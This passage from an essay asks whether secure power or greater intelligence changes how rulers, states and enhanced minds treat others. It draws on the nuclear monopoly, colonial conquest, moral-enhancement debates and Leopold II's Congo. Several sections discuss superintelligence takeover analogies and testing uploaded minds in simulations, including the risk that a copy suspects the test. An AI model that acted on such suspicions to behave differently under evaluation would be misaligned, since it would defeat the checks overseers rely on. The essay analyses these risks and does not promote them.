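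Military planners didn't expect the atomic bomb to win a war against the Soviet Union quickly. The historian David Holloway describes plans in which the Allies would bomb the country, build up their forces in Britain and fight their way back into Europe from North Africa, much as they had in the Second World War. The United States needed British bases, and the Soviet army could have overrun its allies on the continent long before help arrived. Americans were also tired of war. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it could hardly have occupied the Soviet Union after bombing it.

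Leaders also disagreed about how long the lead would last, and those who expected it to last longer had less reason to hurry. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, and his colleague James Conant warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* lists Bush with Groves among those who expected the Soviet Union to take around twenty years.

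These practical obstacles don't fully explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union. By June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could have reached America only on one-way missions. In August 1950, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later, Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

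This fits Quester's view that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. If he is right, the United States objected to starting such a war rather than to killing civilians, since it had burned Japanese cities during a war that Japan began.

Truman's scruples may have mattered too. According to New Books Network's summary of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, he believed nobody should ever use the bomb again and hoped the world would outlaw it. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he refused to let the armed forces take custody of the bombs, saying they killed women and children and were not military weapons. But two months later he told his defence secretary he would use the bomb if he had to. The arsenal also grew about thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, notes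 that the book is about how Truman's thinking evolved, so no single remark should be treated as his settled view.

The practical obstacles are probably enough to explain why there was no attack before 1949. They explain less after that, so the public dislike of striking first and Truman's own reluctance must have counted for more. If his reluctance was decisive, the outcome depended partly on who happened to be president. Several people on Quester's list might have chosen differently.

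### The United States after 1991

The United States gained its second great lead from the Soviet Union's dissolution in December 1991, rather than from an invention. At first it mostly reduced its arms. Its nuclear stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 10,577 in 2000, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. In 1992, newspapers published a leaked Pentagon draft that made preventing the rise of a new rival a central aim, and officials softened it after an outcry. In 1999, the United States and its allies bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the UN Security Council's approval.

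In March 2003, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years that followed. Bacevich, in *Tailors to the Emperor*, traces the doctrine behind the invasion to followers of the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had developed their ideas over decades. If he is right, this resembles disclosure in an individual, because the wish to strike first already existed and the country's lead over other states made acting on it much less dangerous. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* notes similarly that American policy on nuclear proliferation became more forceful while the danger seemed to be shrinking.

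Congress authorised the 2003 invasion of Iraq by large majorities, and most Americans supported it when it began. That makes it hard to believe that democratic norms alone kept the United States from starting a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. Attacking the Soviet Union would have been very dangerous, while Iraq could not strike back at American cities.

### What restraint depended on

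The ratings below use the five features set out at the beginning, and are just as rough as the earlier ones.

| Case | Size of gain | Speed | Security against loss | Independence from others | Change in the mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian conquests, 1510–1533 | Large, over the conquered | One to three years each | Low: revolts, rivals and the crown | Low: local allies, then forced labour | None |
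| Hongi Hika's campaigns, from 1821 | Large, over neighbours | About a year | Low: others could buy muskets | Low: traders and fellow warriors | None |
| Chatham Islands, 1835 | Nearly total, over 1,600 people | Weeks | High for about 25 years | Medium: relied on slave labour | None |
| United States, 1945–1949 | Large, but hard to use | Weeks | Low: others could build the bomb | Medium: allies, Congress and voters | None |
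| United States after 1991 | Large, over every other state | About two years | Fairly high, though Russia kept its nuclear weapons | Medium: allies, Congress and voters | None |

The Māori who invaded the Chatham Islands in 1835 come closest to having had secure power, and they killed or enslaved the Moriori who lived there. This is only weak evidence against the hope that safety alone makes people kind, because the invaders were poor and wanted the land. A group that already had everything it wanted might have left the Moriori alone.

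Being seen as equals did little to protect weaker groups. The Māori tribes that Hongi attacked shared his own tribe's language and customs, and he fought them partly because he took their past victories seriously. The Spaniards cheated and killed Atahualpa even while treating him as a king, although some Spaniards also argued that Native Americans were natural slaves, which made abuse easier to excuse.

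When conquerors needed people, that need protected their lives better than their freedom. At Goa, Albuquerque had the Muslim inhabitants killed but spared the Hindus, whose help and taxes he wanted. The comparison is useful because both groups faced the same commander in the same city in the same week. But Albuquerque also regarded Muslims as enemies of his religion, so need may not fully explain the difference. In Mexico, the Tlaxcalans did well because Cortés needed them as soldiers, while the people he needed as labourers survived the conquest but were then forced to work.

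Voters influence such decisions mainly when they expect to suffer themselves. American leaders answered to voters in 1945, 1950 and 2003, yet made very different decisions. The most obvious difference between the Soviet Union and Iraq was how much harm each could do in return. An opponent's ability to retaliate fits all three American decisions better than equality, need or elections do, though three decisions by one country can't settle the matter.

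### Arguing from a list of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, uses some of these cases to argue that artificial superintelligence is dangerous. It describes thirteen ways such a system could go wrong and matches each with historical or biological examples. Under power asymmetry, it lists Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans, the British in Australia, the East India Company and many others, and also mentions humanity's dominance over other animals. The author, who wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, wants to show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns that already exist.

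The essay refutes the claim that a small group can never take over a much larger society, since one clear case is enough to do that. But it also claims that the stronger side often dictates the future, and a list of successes doesn't show how often this happens, just as a list of famous tyrants doesn't show how unchecked rulers usually behave. The examples also aren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés.

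One reader similarly objected that most people with parasites survive, most companies serve their shareholders reasonably well, and most governments keep control of their own guards. The reader thought the essay should have explained why such defences would fail against a superintelligence, and the author agreed that discussing successful defences would have made it stronger. History has many examples. Japan faced much better-armed Western powers in the 1850s and modernised without losing its independence, and Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army in 1896.

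The essay's section on power asymmetry leaves out the American nuclear monopoly, the best-known case of a state with a great military lead not using it for conquest. It does include Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew, and many of their citizens would say that these leaders' grip on power made them richer. So even the essay's own examples don't show that the winner always treats the losers badly. The section on mercenaries describes Napoleon's Polish soldiers in Haiti, some of whom refused to help put down a slave revolt and joined the rebels. The essay presents them as a warning to employers, but for the Haitians they were an effective check on French power.

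Some of the examples are also unreliable. The essay repeats the story that Soviet factories met their quotas by making a few enormous, useless nails. Readers traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. An economist in the discussion had heard it many times, so the mistake is common. Stories that make a point neatly tend to spread whether or not they are true, so any collection of striking precedents will include some unreliable ones.

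A better list would choose cases by the size of the lead. A historian could take every first contact between 1500 and 1900 in which only one society had firearms, and record whether the side with firearms conquered, enslaved, traded or left. Many of the peaceful visits would be hard to find, because people had little reason to write about a crew that bought food and sailed away.

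## Whether gains in intelligence improve conduct

The rulers and states discussed so far gained power without anyone becoming more intelligent. In an upload or an enhanced person, the mind itself would also change. Some writers expect better reasoning to make people treat others better, while other writers fear that it would mainly make people more dangerous.

### The case that reason improves us

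In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on may travel further than he intended. Suppose a farmer complains that nobody should take what another man has worked for. If he then withholds his labourers' wages, they can apply the same rule to him. To be consistent, he has to pay them or explain why their case is different. Singer thinks this pressure to be consistent has gradually extended people's concern beyond their own family and tribe, and that their concern should eventually cover animals.

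In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that a "moral Flynn effect" contributed to the decline of violence and the spread of civil rights. The Flynn effect, named after James Flynn, is the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade during the twentieth century. The largest gains were in abstract reasoning, which Pinker thinks also helps people see a situation from someone else's position. Flynn recalled asking his father, who had some racial prejudices, how he would feel if he woke up black, and his father thought the question was stupid because nobody had ever woken up black.

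Singer's escalator argument applies only to people who want to justify themselves to others. An egoist can consistently say that everyone should pursue their own interests, and then pursue his own. A ruler whom nobody can remove has less need to give reasons, so he might feel less of this pressure than the farmer even if he is more intelligent.

### The case that intelligence without morality is dangerous

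The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the best-known argument on the other side in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). It has five steps:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups do enormous harm.
3. In a very large population, a few people will want to do such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
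4. Nobody yet knows how to make humanity that much more moral.
5. Faster scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, until someone finds out how.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save that many at once. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card.

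The third step depends heavily on how many people have access to dangerous technology. If one person in a million would use a weapon capable of killing everyone, and a million people could build one, the chance that at least one would use it is 63%. A treatment that made half of the would-be killers harmless would reduce this only to 39%. Reducing it to 1% would require reforming 99 out of every 100 of them or limiting access to about 10,000 people. Moral enhancement would therefore have to reach the worst people, and making the average person kinder might hardly help.

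The philosopher John Harris called the first step absurd. He gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who helped stop a bomber in 2009, and pointed out that a vaccine can go on saving lives forever. Persson and Savulescu replied that a rescuer has to be in the right emergency, which is rare. They added that a worldwide programme took ten years to eradicate smallpox, whereas someone who released the virus at major airports could probably cause a global epidemic much faster.

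Harris's argument seems stronger for most kinds of harm. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and its eradication keeps saving lives every year at almost no cost. More intelligent people would presumably make more discoveries of that kind. But later benefits cannot make up for human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive them, so the first step is much more convincing for extinction than for ordinary harm.

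Harris thinks that cognitive enhancement alone would improve morality. His example is racism, which rests partly on false beliefs that education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but they think people often lack the motivation to do what they know is right. Harris himself had said that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. He considers the freedom to fail in this way part of being moral and objects to treatments that would remove it.

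Motivation alone can also be dangerous. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) distinguishes an enhancement that would improve morality from one that would only make people more motivated to be moral. A fanatic who became more motivated to do what he thought was right would be worse for everyone else. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) answers that effective moral enhancement would presuppose moral reasoning. If so, it would need good judgement as well as strong motives, and Persson and Savulescu's position is closer to Harris's than it seems.

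Critics also worried that Persson and Savulescu wanted to slow down research on cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that this would delay moral enhancement too, since finding it requires clever researchers. But Persson and Savulescu say they want both kinds of research to go ahead. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) objects that if people are as morally flawed as the argument assumes, the people who design the enhancement will be flawed too. This objection isn't decisive, because people with little self-control can still keep temptation out of reach, but it is a good reason to worry about who would choose the design.

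Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, describes the debate as extremely polarised, with no consensus on any relevant aspect. More recent work includes *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about one possible treatment.

Persson and Savulescu accept that violence may have become rarer, as Pinker argues, but reply that a single outbreak could now kill everyone. Both claims could be true. Persson and Savulescu even quote Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as typical tribal warfare. Anthropologists dispute the tribal figures, but Persson and Savulescu's argument doesn't depend on whether they are accurate. Similarly, a person who became much more intelligent might have better intentions and still be more dangerous,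 if his ability to do harm grew faster than his intentions improved.

### Whether conduct improved as test scores rose

The record is mixed on whether rising intelligence makes people less violent. In the United States, the homicide rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980 while intelligence test scores were rising. In Norway, scores peaked among men born in about 1975 and then declined. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so it can't be due to a change in which families had children. Yet Norway's homicide rate has fallen since the early 1990s, and the country introduced same-sex marriage in 2009.

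American scores may have started falling too. Elizabeth Dworak and her colleagues (2023) found that adults' scores on online tests taken between 2006 and 2018 fell in verbal reasoning and completing patterns, but rose in mentally rotating objects. The drop may partly reflect changes in who took the tests or how hard they tried.

These comparisons suggest that any moral effect of a few IQ points is small enough for policing, drugs or politics to hide it. They don't refute Pinker, because many other things affect violence, and moral progress might depend on the ideas of an earlier generation that scored higher.

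Comparisons between individuals give more support to the view that intelligence improves conduct. Ian Deary and his colleagues reported in 2008 that British children who scored higher on intelligence tests at ten were less racist and more supportive of working women at thirty. However, intelligent people may just know better which answers are respectable. Geoffrey Wodtke found in 2016 that white Americans with larger vocabularies expressed less prejudice against black people but were generally no more likely to support policies meant to reduce racial inequality.

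Thomas Frisell and his colleagues reported in 2012 that, among about 700,000 Swedish men, those who scored higher on intelligence tests at military enlistment were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The link was about half as strong between full brothers, so something families share explains part of it. The rest could be because more intelligent men get better jobs or are better at avoiding being caught.

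### Gains from school and from salt

Raising some people's intelligence and not others' would help show what a gain in intelligence does. Governments have come close to doing this by accident through school reforms. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 142 results from more than 600,000 people and found a gain of about one to five IQ points for each extra year of education.

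Some of these results come from strong natural experiments, events that affect some people and not others nearly at random. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year raised men's scores at military enlistment by about 3.7 points. The evidence for higher education is weaker. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* splits the combined results into gains of about 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of basic education and 1.2 for a year of higher education, and questions whether the last gain is real.

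Sweden made a similar reform, and Randi Hjalmarsson and her colleagues found in 2015 that each extra year of schooling reduced men's chance of a criminal conviction by about 7%. This is some of the best evidence that the same change can raise intelligence and improve conduct. But school also keeps teenagers busy, teaches them to follow rules and helps them earn more later, any of which could reduce crime even if their reasoning didn't improve. Education may also improve particular skills more than general intelligence.

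Iodine has fewer side effects of this kind because it involves no teaching. Iodine deficiency during pregnancy impairs the child's brain development. In *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) compared Americans born before and after manufacturers began adding iodine to salt in 1924, in regions with different amounts of iodine in their soil and water. They estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. They inferred this indirectly from which men the army assigned to its air forces, where it preferred men with high test scores.

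A gain of fifteen IQ points is half the smaller gain that tsvibt considers, and people got it from cheap iodised salt, without competing for it. Historians could use it to test both sides' predictions. If intelligence improves conduct, criminal convictions should have fallen most among people born after 1924 in the places that had lacked iodine. But these people grew up with their higher intelligence, as did most of their neighbours, so they would still be poor evidence about a rapid gain.

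### Whether ethics professors behave better

If Singer's escalator works well, ethics professors should behave better than other professors, because they spend their careers reasoning about how to behave. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years checking whether they do.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published their largest survey of professors in 2014. About 60% of the ethicists thought eating mammal meat was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, a rate not reliably different from those of the other groups. Ethicists were also no more likely to vote or to answer emails that seemed to come from students. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that academic libraries were missing specialised ethics books about 50% more often than comparable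 philosophy books.

The professors differed more in what they studied than in how well they could reason, so comparing them doesn't directly test the effect of intelligence. People may also take up ethics because they find it hard to be good, in which case they might have behaved worse without it. Still, the findings support Persson and Savulescu's claim that knowing what is right often isn't enough to make people do it.

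A later experiment was more encouraging. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer randomly assigned students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. In 2020 they reported that the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. An argument can evidently change what people do, at least for a few weeks and when a vegetarian lunch costs about the same as one with meat. But the students needed someone to show them the argument, and a more intelligent person who never looked for one might not change at all.

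### Cooperation that depends on needing each other

Several writers hope that intelligent people will be good to others because they understand that cooperation pays. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the link between intelligence and cooperation with students, who played several kinds of game for money. In the most important one, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each receives these points:

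| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

In one experiment, students played a repeated game in pairs, and after each round each pair had a 75% chance of playing again. Students with higher and lower intelligence scores were in separate sessions but weren't told this. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but by the end the higher-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the other group about 40%.

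This large difference seems to have come from skill rather than kindness. Proto and colleagues found that lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but ruined a profitable arrangement. The researchers interpret this as a failure to stick to a plan. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups kept to their agreements about equally well. Afterwards, the groups were also about equally likely to say that they had cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice.

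Whether higher-scoring players cooperated depended on the circumstances. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session. Part of the reason is that cooperating is worthwhile only if enough partners reciprocate, and more must do so when another round is less likely. If every partner either cooperates until betrayed or always defects, at least 16% must be cooperators when the chance of another round is 75%, and at least 38% when it is 50%.

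To see what happens when one player stops needing the other, let *g* be what a player gains by defecting once, *L* what he loses in each later round when his partner stops cooperating, and δ the chance of another round. With a partner who cooperates until betrayed, he does better by continuing to cooperate if

*g* < *L* × δ / (1 − δ).

In this game, *g* is 2, *L* is 23 and δ is 0.75, so a player who defects would gain 2 points and expect to lose 69. If he owned a machine that could replace his partner and guarantee him 48 points in every later round, *L* would fall to zero and he would do better by defecting, however long the game lasted. A more intelligent player would work this out sooner. The experiment is good evidence that intelligent people who need each other cooperate more, but we can predict little from it about how they would treat people they no longer need.

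The players also didn't know who was more intelligent, whereas everyone would probably know about an upload. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) reports that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best, but gave way when the two players' payoffs were more unequal. Knowing that they are more intelligent therefore seems to change how people behave, though not always for the worse.

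We would learn more from games in which the other person has no power, such as dictator games, where one player decides how much money to give the other. The results are inconsistent. In a 2013 study by Chia-Ching Chen and three colleagues, students with higher scores on the maths section of an American university admissions test gave more, but students with better university grades gave less. So there is no clear sign that intelligence makes people kinder or crueller to someone who can't respond.

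### Intelligent rulers

High intelligence doesn't stop a regime's leaders from committing genocide. Before the main Nuremberg trial, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to 21 leading Nazis. Their average score was 128, higher than about 97% of people score, and Hermann Göring scored 138. These scores aren't evidence that intelligence makes people worse, because the leaders of most governments would probably also score well.

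Monarchs provide a fairer comparison because they inherited their positions. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *History's Masters* found that abler European monarchs ruled more successful states. But a successful state isn't necessarily a kind one, and the paper measures success partly by changes in territory, so an able king who conquered his neighbours would count as successful.

In the early twentieth century, the biologist Frederick Adams Woods graded European royals on both intellect and virtue, and reported that the two tended to go together. There are two reasons to doubt this finding. Woods was a eugenicist, and *An "American Galton"* (2025) describes his method as an attempt to demonstrate that heredity was the main influence on intelligence, morality and history. He also based both sets of grades on biographical accounts, and a writer who admires a king for his cleverness is likely to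 praise his character too, which would produce a correlation even if there were none in reality.

### What humans did with their lead over other animals

Humans are the only species known to have gained an enormous intellectual lead over all the others, and most other animals have fared badly as a result. Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the total weight of mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals only 4%. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. Few people hate these animals, which suggests that a powerful group can cause great suffering to a weaker one just because it finds the weaker group useful.

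The comparison is less useful for predicting the effects of a sudden gain in intelligence. The writer David Chapman points out that humans had roughly their present intelligence for a very long time before they had much power. He attributes their power to technologies that accumulated over the last few thousand years, mainly through culture rather than any increase in innate intelligence.

The fate of an Australian expedition supports Chapman. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well, partly because the explorers didn't know how to prepare a local plant safely. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. But Chapman goes too far when he says early humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Before they had farms, humans had fire, spread across most of the world, and probably helped wipe out many large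 animals.

If culture matters this much, a sudden genius would still depend on other people's knowledge, and might gain power slowly at first. But an upload could read most of what humanity has written, so it would start with far more accumulated culture than an early human had. Our treatment of animals has also changed greatly without any change in innate intelligence. People have become more concerned about animals, and many countries have banned cruelty that was once normal. But people have also become better able to exploit animals, and the world's meat consumption per person has nearly doubled since 1961.

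### Enhancing someone who is already decent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes augmentation, in which engineers would start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a decent person's, and make it much more intelligent. They wouldn't have to write down human values or teach them to a machine, because the person would already have them. The approach works only if those values survive the process and are good enough for the person's new position.

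Values might not survive many upgrades. Suppose an upload goes through twenty upgrades, each with a 5% chance of damaging its values. The chance that its values come through all twenty undamaged is 36%. If testers could catch and reverse four out of five harmful changes, that chance would rise to 82%. Bostrom suggests a similar check for emulations, in which developers would enhance some copies gradually while less enhanced copies watched them for signs of corruption.

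An upload would be easier to test than a ruler, because developers could put a copy in a simulated world where it seemed to have secure power and see what it did. This would partly solve the King Lear problem. But a very intelligent copy might suspect a test, and deleting it afterwards might amount to killing a person.

Even perfectly preserved human values might not make uploads safe. One writer on AI and ethics argues that uploads "are not aligned", because humans are not aligned with each other. By "aligned" he means having no selfish desires and wanting only what is best for other people. Even loving parents don't meet that standard, and human societies rely on police and courts. An upload could copy itself, run faster than any opponent and share knowledge directly with its copies. He therefore thinks uploading would be more dangerous than AI unless a well-aligned superintelligence could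 enforce the law. He doubts virtual palaces would satisfy a dictator, who would still want admiration and the power to impose his own idea of how others should live.

Someone can fall short of this demanding standard without being a tyrant. If Herd is right that a secure ruler could make everyone rich with almost no sacrifice, ordinary decency might be enough. But ordinary people behave well partly because of the law, as the writer says, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how an upload that could escape the law would behave.

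A person with good intentions may also lack the skill to govern. When someone in an online discussion asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world, one participant answered "probably yes". He said that being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general, and that hardly anyone has thought carefully about how to be a good god-emperor. Such a ruler would have to let people live freely while stopping any of them from causing a catastrophe, and mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The ruler's values might also fail in such an unfamiliar situation, as Dai worries.

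Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still see human enhancement as one of the more hopeful options. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they call for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development and suggest using the time to make some humans much more intelligent so that they can work on making AI safe. According to a participant in the same discussion, Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence helps with moral judgement and that a human is a better starting point than an AI, but he considers enhancement the least bad option, not a safe one.

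The argument that power corrupts people without their knowing beforehand that it will applies less to this plan, because the enhanced people would do research rather than rule. A thousand enhanced researchers who depend on salaries and can criticise each other's work would be much less dangerous than one enhanced ruler. The plan becomes riskier if they succeed, because whoever first understood how to control a superintelligence might be tempted to do so.

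The main practical problem in 2026 is time. Enhancing adults would help soonest, but nobody has shown how to raise an adult's intelligence by a large amount. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to help parents choose among embryos and claimed that picking the best of ten would add more than six IQ points on average. Even if the claim is right, that is a small fraction of the seven standard deviations, or 105 points, that some advocates want. Children with much larger gains would still take decades to become researchers, so the plan depends on nobody else building superintelligence before then.

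Embryo selection might provide better evidence about whether intelligence improves conduct. The embryo that parents prefer sometimes fails to implant and they have a child from another, so chance partly decides which children have the higher predicted intelligence. Researchers could compare how children from preferred embryos and children from the others treat people as they grow up. They would need many families, because the differences would probably be small. If six IQ points changed conduct by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a study would need about 6,300 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

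## What institutional checks show about conduct without them

It would take decades to learn how a generation of enhanced children treats other people. Citizens can rarely wait that long to find out what a ruler is like, so they often let him govern with checks in place in case he turns out badly.

People draw three conclusions about human behaviour from institutional checks. The first is that whoever built them had good reason to expect abuse. The second is that officials behave worse when a check disappears, and there is good evidence for this. The third is that someone who has behaved well under checks for years would also behave well without them. But such a record is a poor guide to what that person would do with secure power, which is what we most want to predict.

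### Why people build checks

In February 1788, James Madison defended the proposed United States Constitution in an essay now known as *Federalist 51*. He wanted to stop any one branch of government from gradually taking over the powers of the others. His solution was to give the people who ran each branch the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. An ambitious senator, for example, would defend the Senate's powers because they were also his own. The plan could work even if few people in government cared much about liberty.

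In *Federalist 51*, Madison conceded that the need for checks on government might be a reflection on human nature. "If men were angels," he wrote, "no government would be necessary." Because men would be governing other men, he argued that a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself.

Madison evidently expected some officials to abuse their power, but we can't infer that he expected most of them to. If abuse would do harm *L* and has probability *p*, a check that reliably prevents it at a cost of *c* is worth having whenever

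*p* × *L* > *c*.

If a tyranny would do a thousand times as much harm as a check on power, the check is justified when the chance of tyranny is more than one in a thousand. People can therefore adopt a check without expecting tyranny, just as a family can insure its house without expecting a fire. Decades before James Madison, the philosopher David Hume wrote that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave, though he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. About a week after writing that government would be unnecessary if men were angels, Madison wrote that people also have qualities that justify some esteem and confidence.

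The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied much older checks on power. In 1993 he published a survey of 48 small societies and argued that many of them were egalitarian because their members deliberately kept them that way. If a man became too bossy, the others might criticise him, laugh at him, ignore his orders or move away. In extreme cases they killed him. Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari in the 1960s, described a mild version. When he bought them an enormous ox for Christmas, they told him for days that it was thin and worthless. They belittled each other's kills in the same way, and one man told Lee that this stopped young hunters from thinking of themselves as chiefs.

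These customs are useful evidence because the people who practised them hadn't copied them from a European constitution, although neighbouring bands may have learned from each other. Some anthropologists attribute the equality more to circumstances than to customs. People who often move camp and store little food have few possessions for a bully to seize, and they can easily leave him. That may explain much of the equality, but not why successful hunters had to put up with insults.

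Boehm may be right, but a band needs some defence against bullies even when they are rare. Suppose 5% of men would try to dominate the others if they could. A band with ten men has a 40% chance of including at least one, and over several generations it will almost certainly have to deal with one. We would therefore expect a custom of mocking proud hunters whether nearly every man would become a tyrant given the chance or only one in twenty would. The custom is good evidence that would-be tyrants exist, but it hardly helps us decide between the change and selection accounts.

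### Checks as bargains

Some historians and economists doubt that checks record lessons about character at all. They see them as bargains between groups that each wanted something.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that English kings became more reliable borrowers once Parliament could check their power. Kings had a long record of breaking promises to their lenders. In 1672, for example, Charles II stopped repaying bankers who had lent him more than a million pounds, because he wanted the money for a war against the Dutch. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained firm control over taxes, and the king later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Lenders now had some assurance that the government would repay them, and its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The new arrangement gave the king money for his wars and secured the property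 of the wealthy men in Parliament. Lenders may have been slower to trust it than this suggests, since Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest on British government debt stayed high for decades.

In 2000, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained the spread of voting rights in a similar way. When a crowd threatens revolution, the rich can promise to share some of their wealth, but they have no reason to keep the promise once the crowd goes home. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise harder to break. On this view, Britain's ruling class extended the vote in 1832 mainly because it feared revolution.

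This objection is partly right. The men who negotiated these settlements were protecting their own interests, and not every constitution is a considered judgement about what power does to people. But their bargains also rested on an expectation of abuse, since they wouldn't have needed a guarantee from a king they could rely on to pay his debts.

The bargainers, though, expected only that a king would break his word when he badly needed money and nobody could stop him. A kind king might do that too, if he believed he was saving his country from invasion. A king with unlimited money, like Herd's ruler with a superintelligence, would have no such reason to cheat his lenders. The history of these checks is therefore better evidence about rulers who want something from their subjects than about rulers who already have all they want.

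### One king in two countries

We would learn more by comparing the same person's conduct with and without institutional checks. Leopold II, whom Cousin_it cited against Herd, comes close to allowing this. From 1885 to 1908 he was both the constitutional king of the Belgians and, in effect, the private owner of the Congo Free State, an African territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium.

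In Belgium, a minister had to countersign each of Leopold's official acts, and ministers depended on parliament. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour, and in 1893 it extended the vote from about 137,000 people to nearly 1.4 million. In the Congo he answered to no parliament. His agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber, held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough, and killed or mutilated people who resisted. Rubber exports rose from about 100 tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901. Estimates of how many people the Congo lost range from about one million to ten million or more. The estimates vary because nobody had counted the population beforehand and because disease also killed many people.

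The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses Leopold to illustrate a theory he developed with several colleagues. According to the theory, any leader has to satisfy the people whose support keeps him in power. If there are many, he can't afford to pay each one, so he does better by providing things that benefit everyone, such as schools and safe streets. If there are only a few, he can pay them with what he takes from everyone else. A Belgian government needed the support of a large and growing number of voters, while in the Congo Leopold needed only the officials and soldiers who worked for him.

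Other differences between the two countries could explain his conduct. Leopold and his agents regarded Africans as inferior. He never visited the Congo, so he didn't have to see what his agents were doing. The new demand for rubber tyres made cruelty far more profitable there than it could have been in Belgium. The historian Jules Marchal estimated that Leopold made at least 220 million francs from the colony.

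Comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997, helps separate some of these explanations. Mobutu was Congolese himself and apparently stole billions of dollars from the country, so a ruler can plunder a country without racial contempt for its people. But far fewer people died under Mobutu's system than under Leopold's, so racism or the profits from rubber may well explain much of the killing.

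Later events give some support to Bueno de Mesquita. After an international campaign against the abuses, the Belgian parliament took over the Congo in 1908. The worst abuses then declined, even though the colony was still just as far away and racism persisted among its new rulers. However, wild rubber was becoming scarce and Asian plantations soon drove down its price, so the abuses would have become less profitable anyway. Belgian officials also continued to use forced labour.

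Ministers and parliament made most of the decisions in Belgium for which Leopold gets credit, so the Belgian half of the comparison is weaker than it looks. His reign there shows how the country's institutions worked, not that he became kinder when others could stop him. Belgians who knew him only as a constitutional king would have had little idea of what he would do in the Congo.

### Parking in New York

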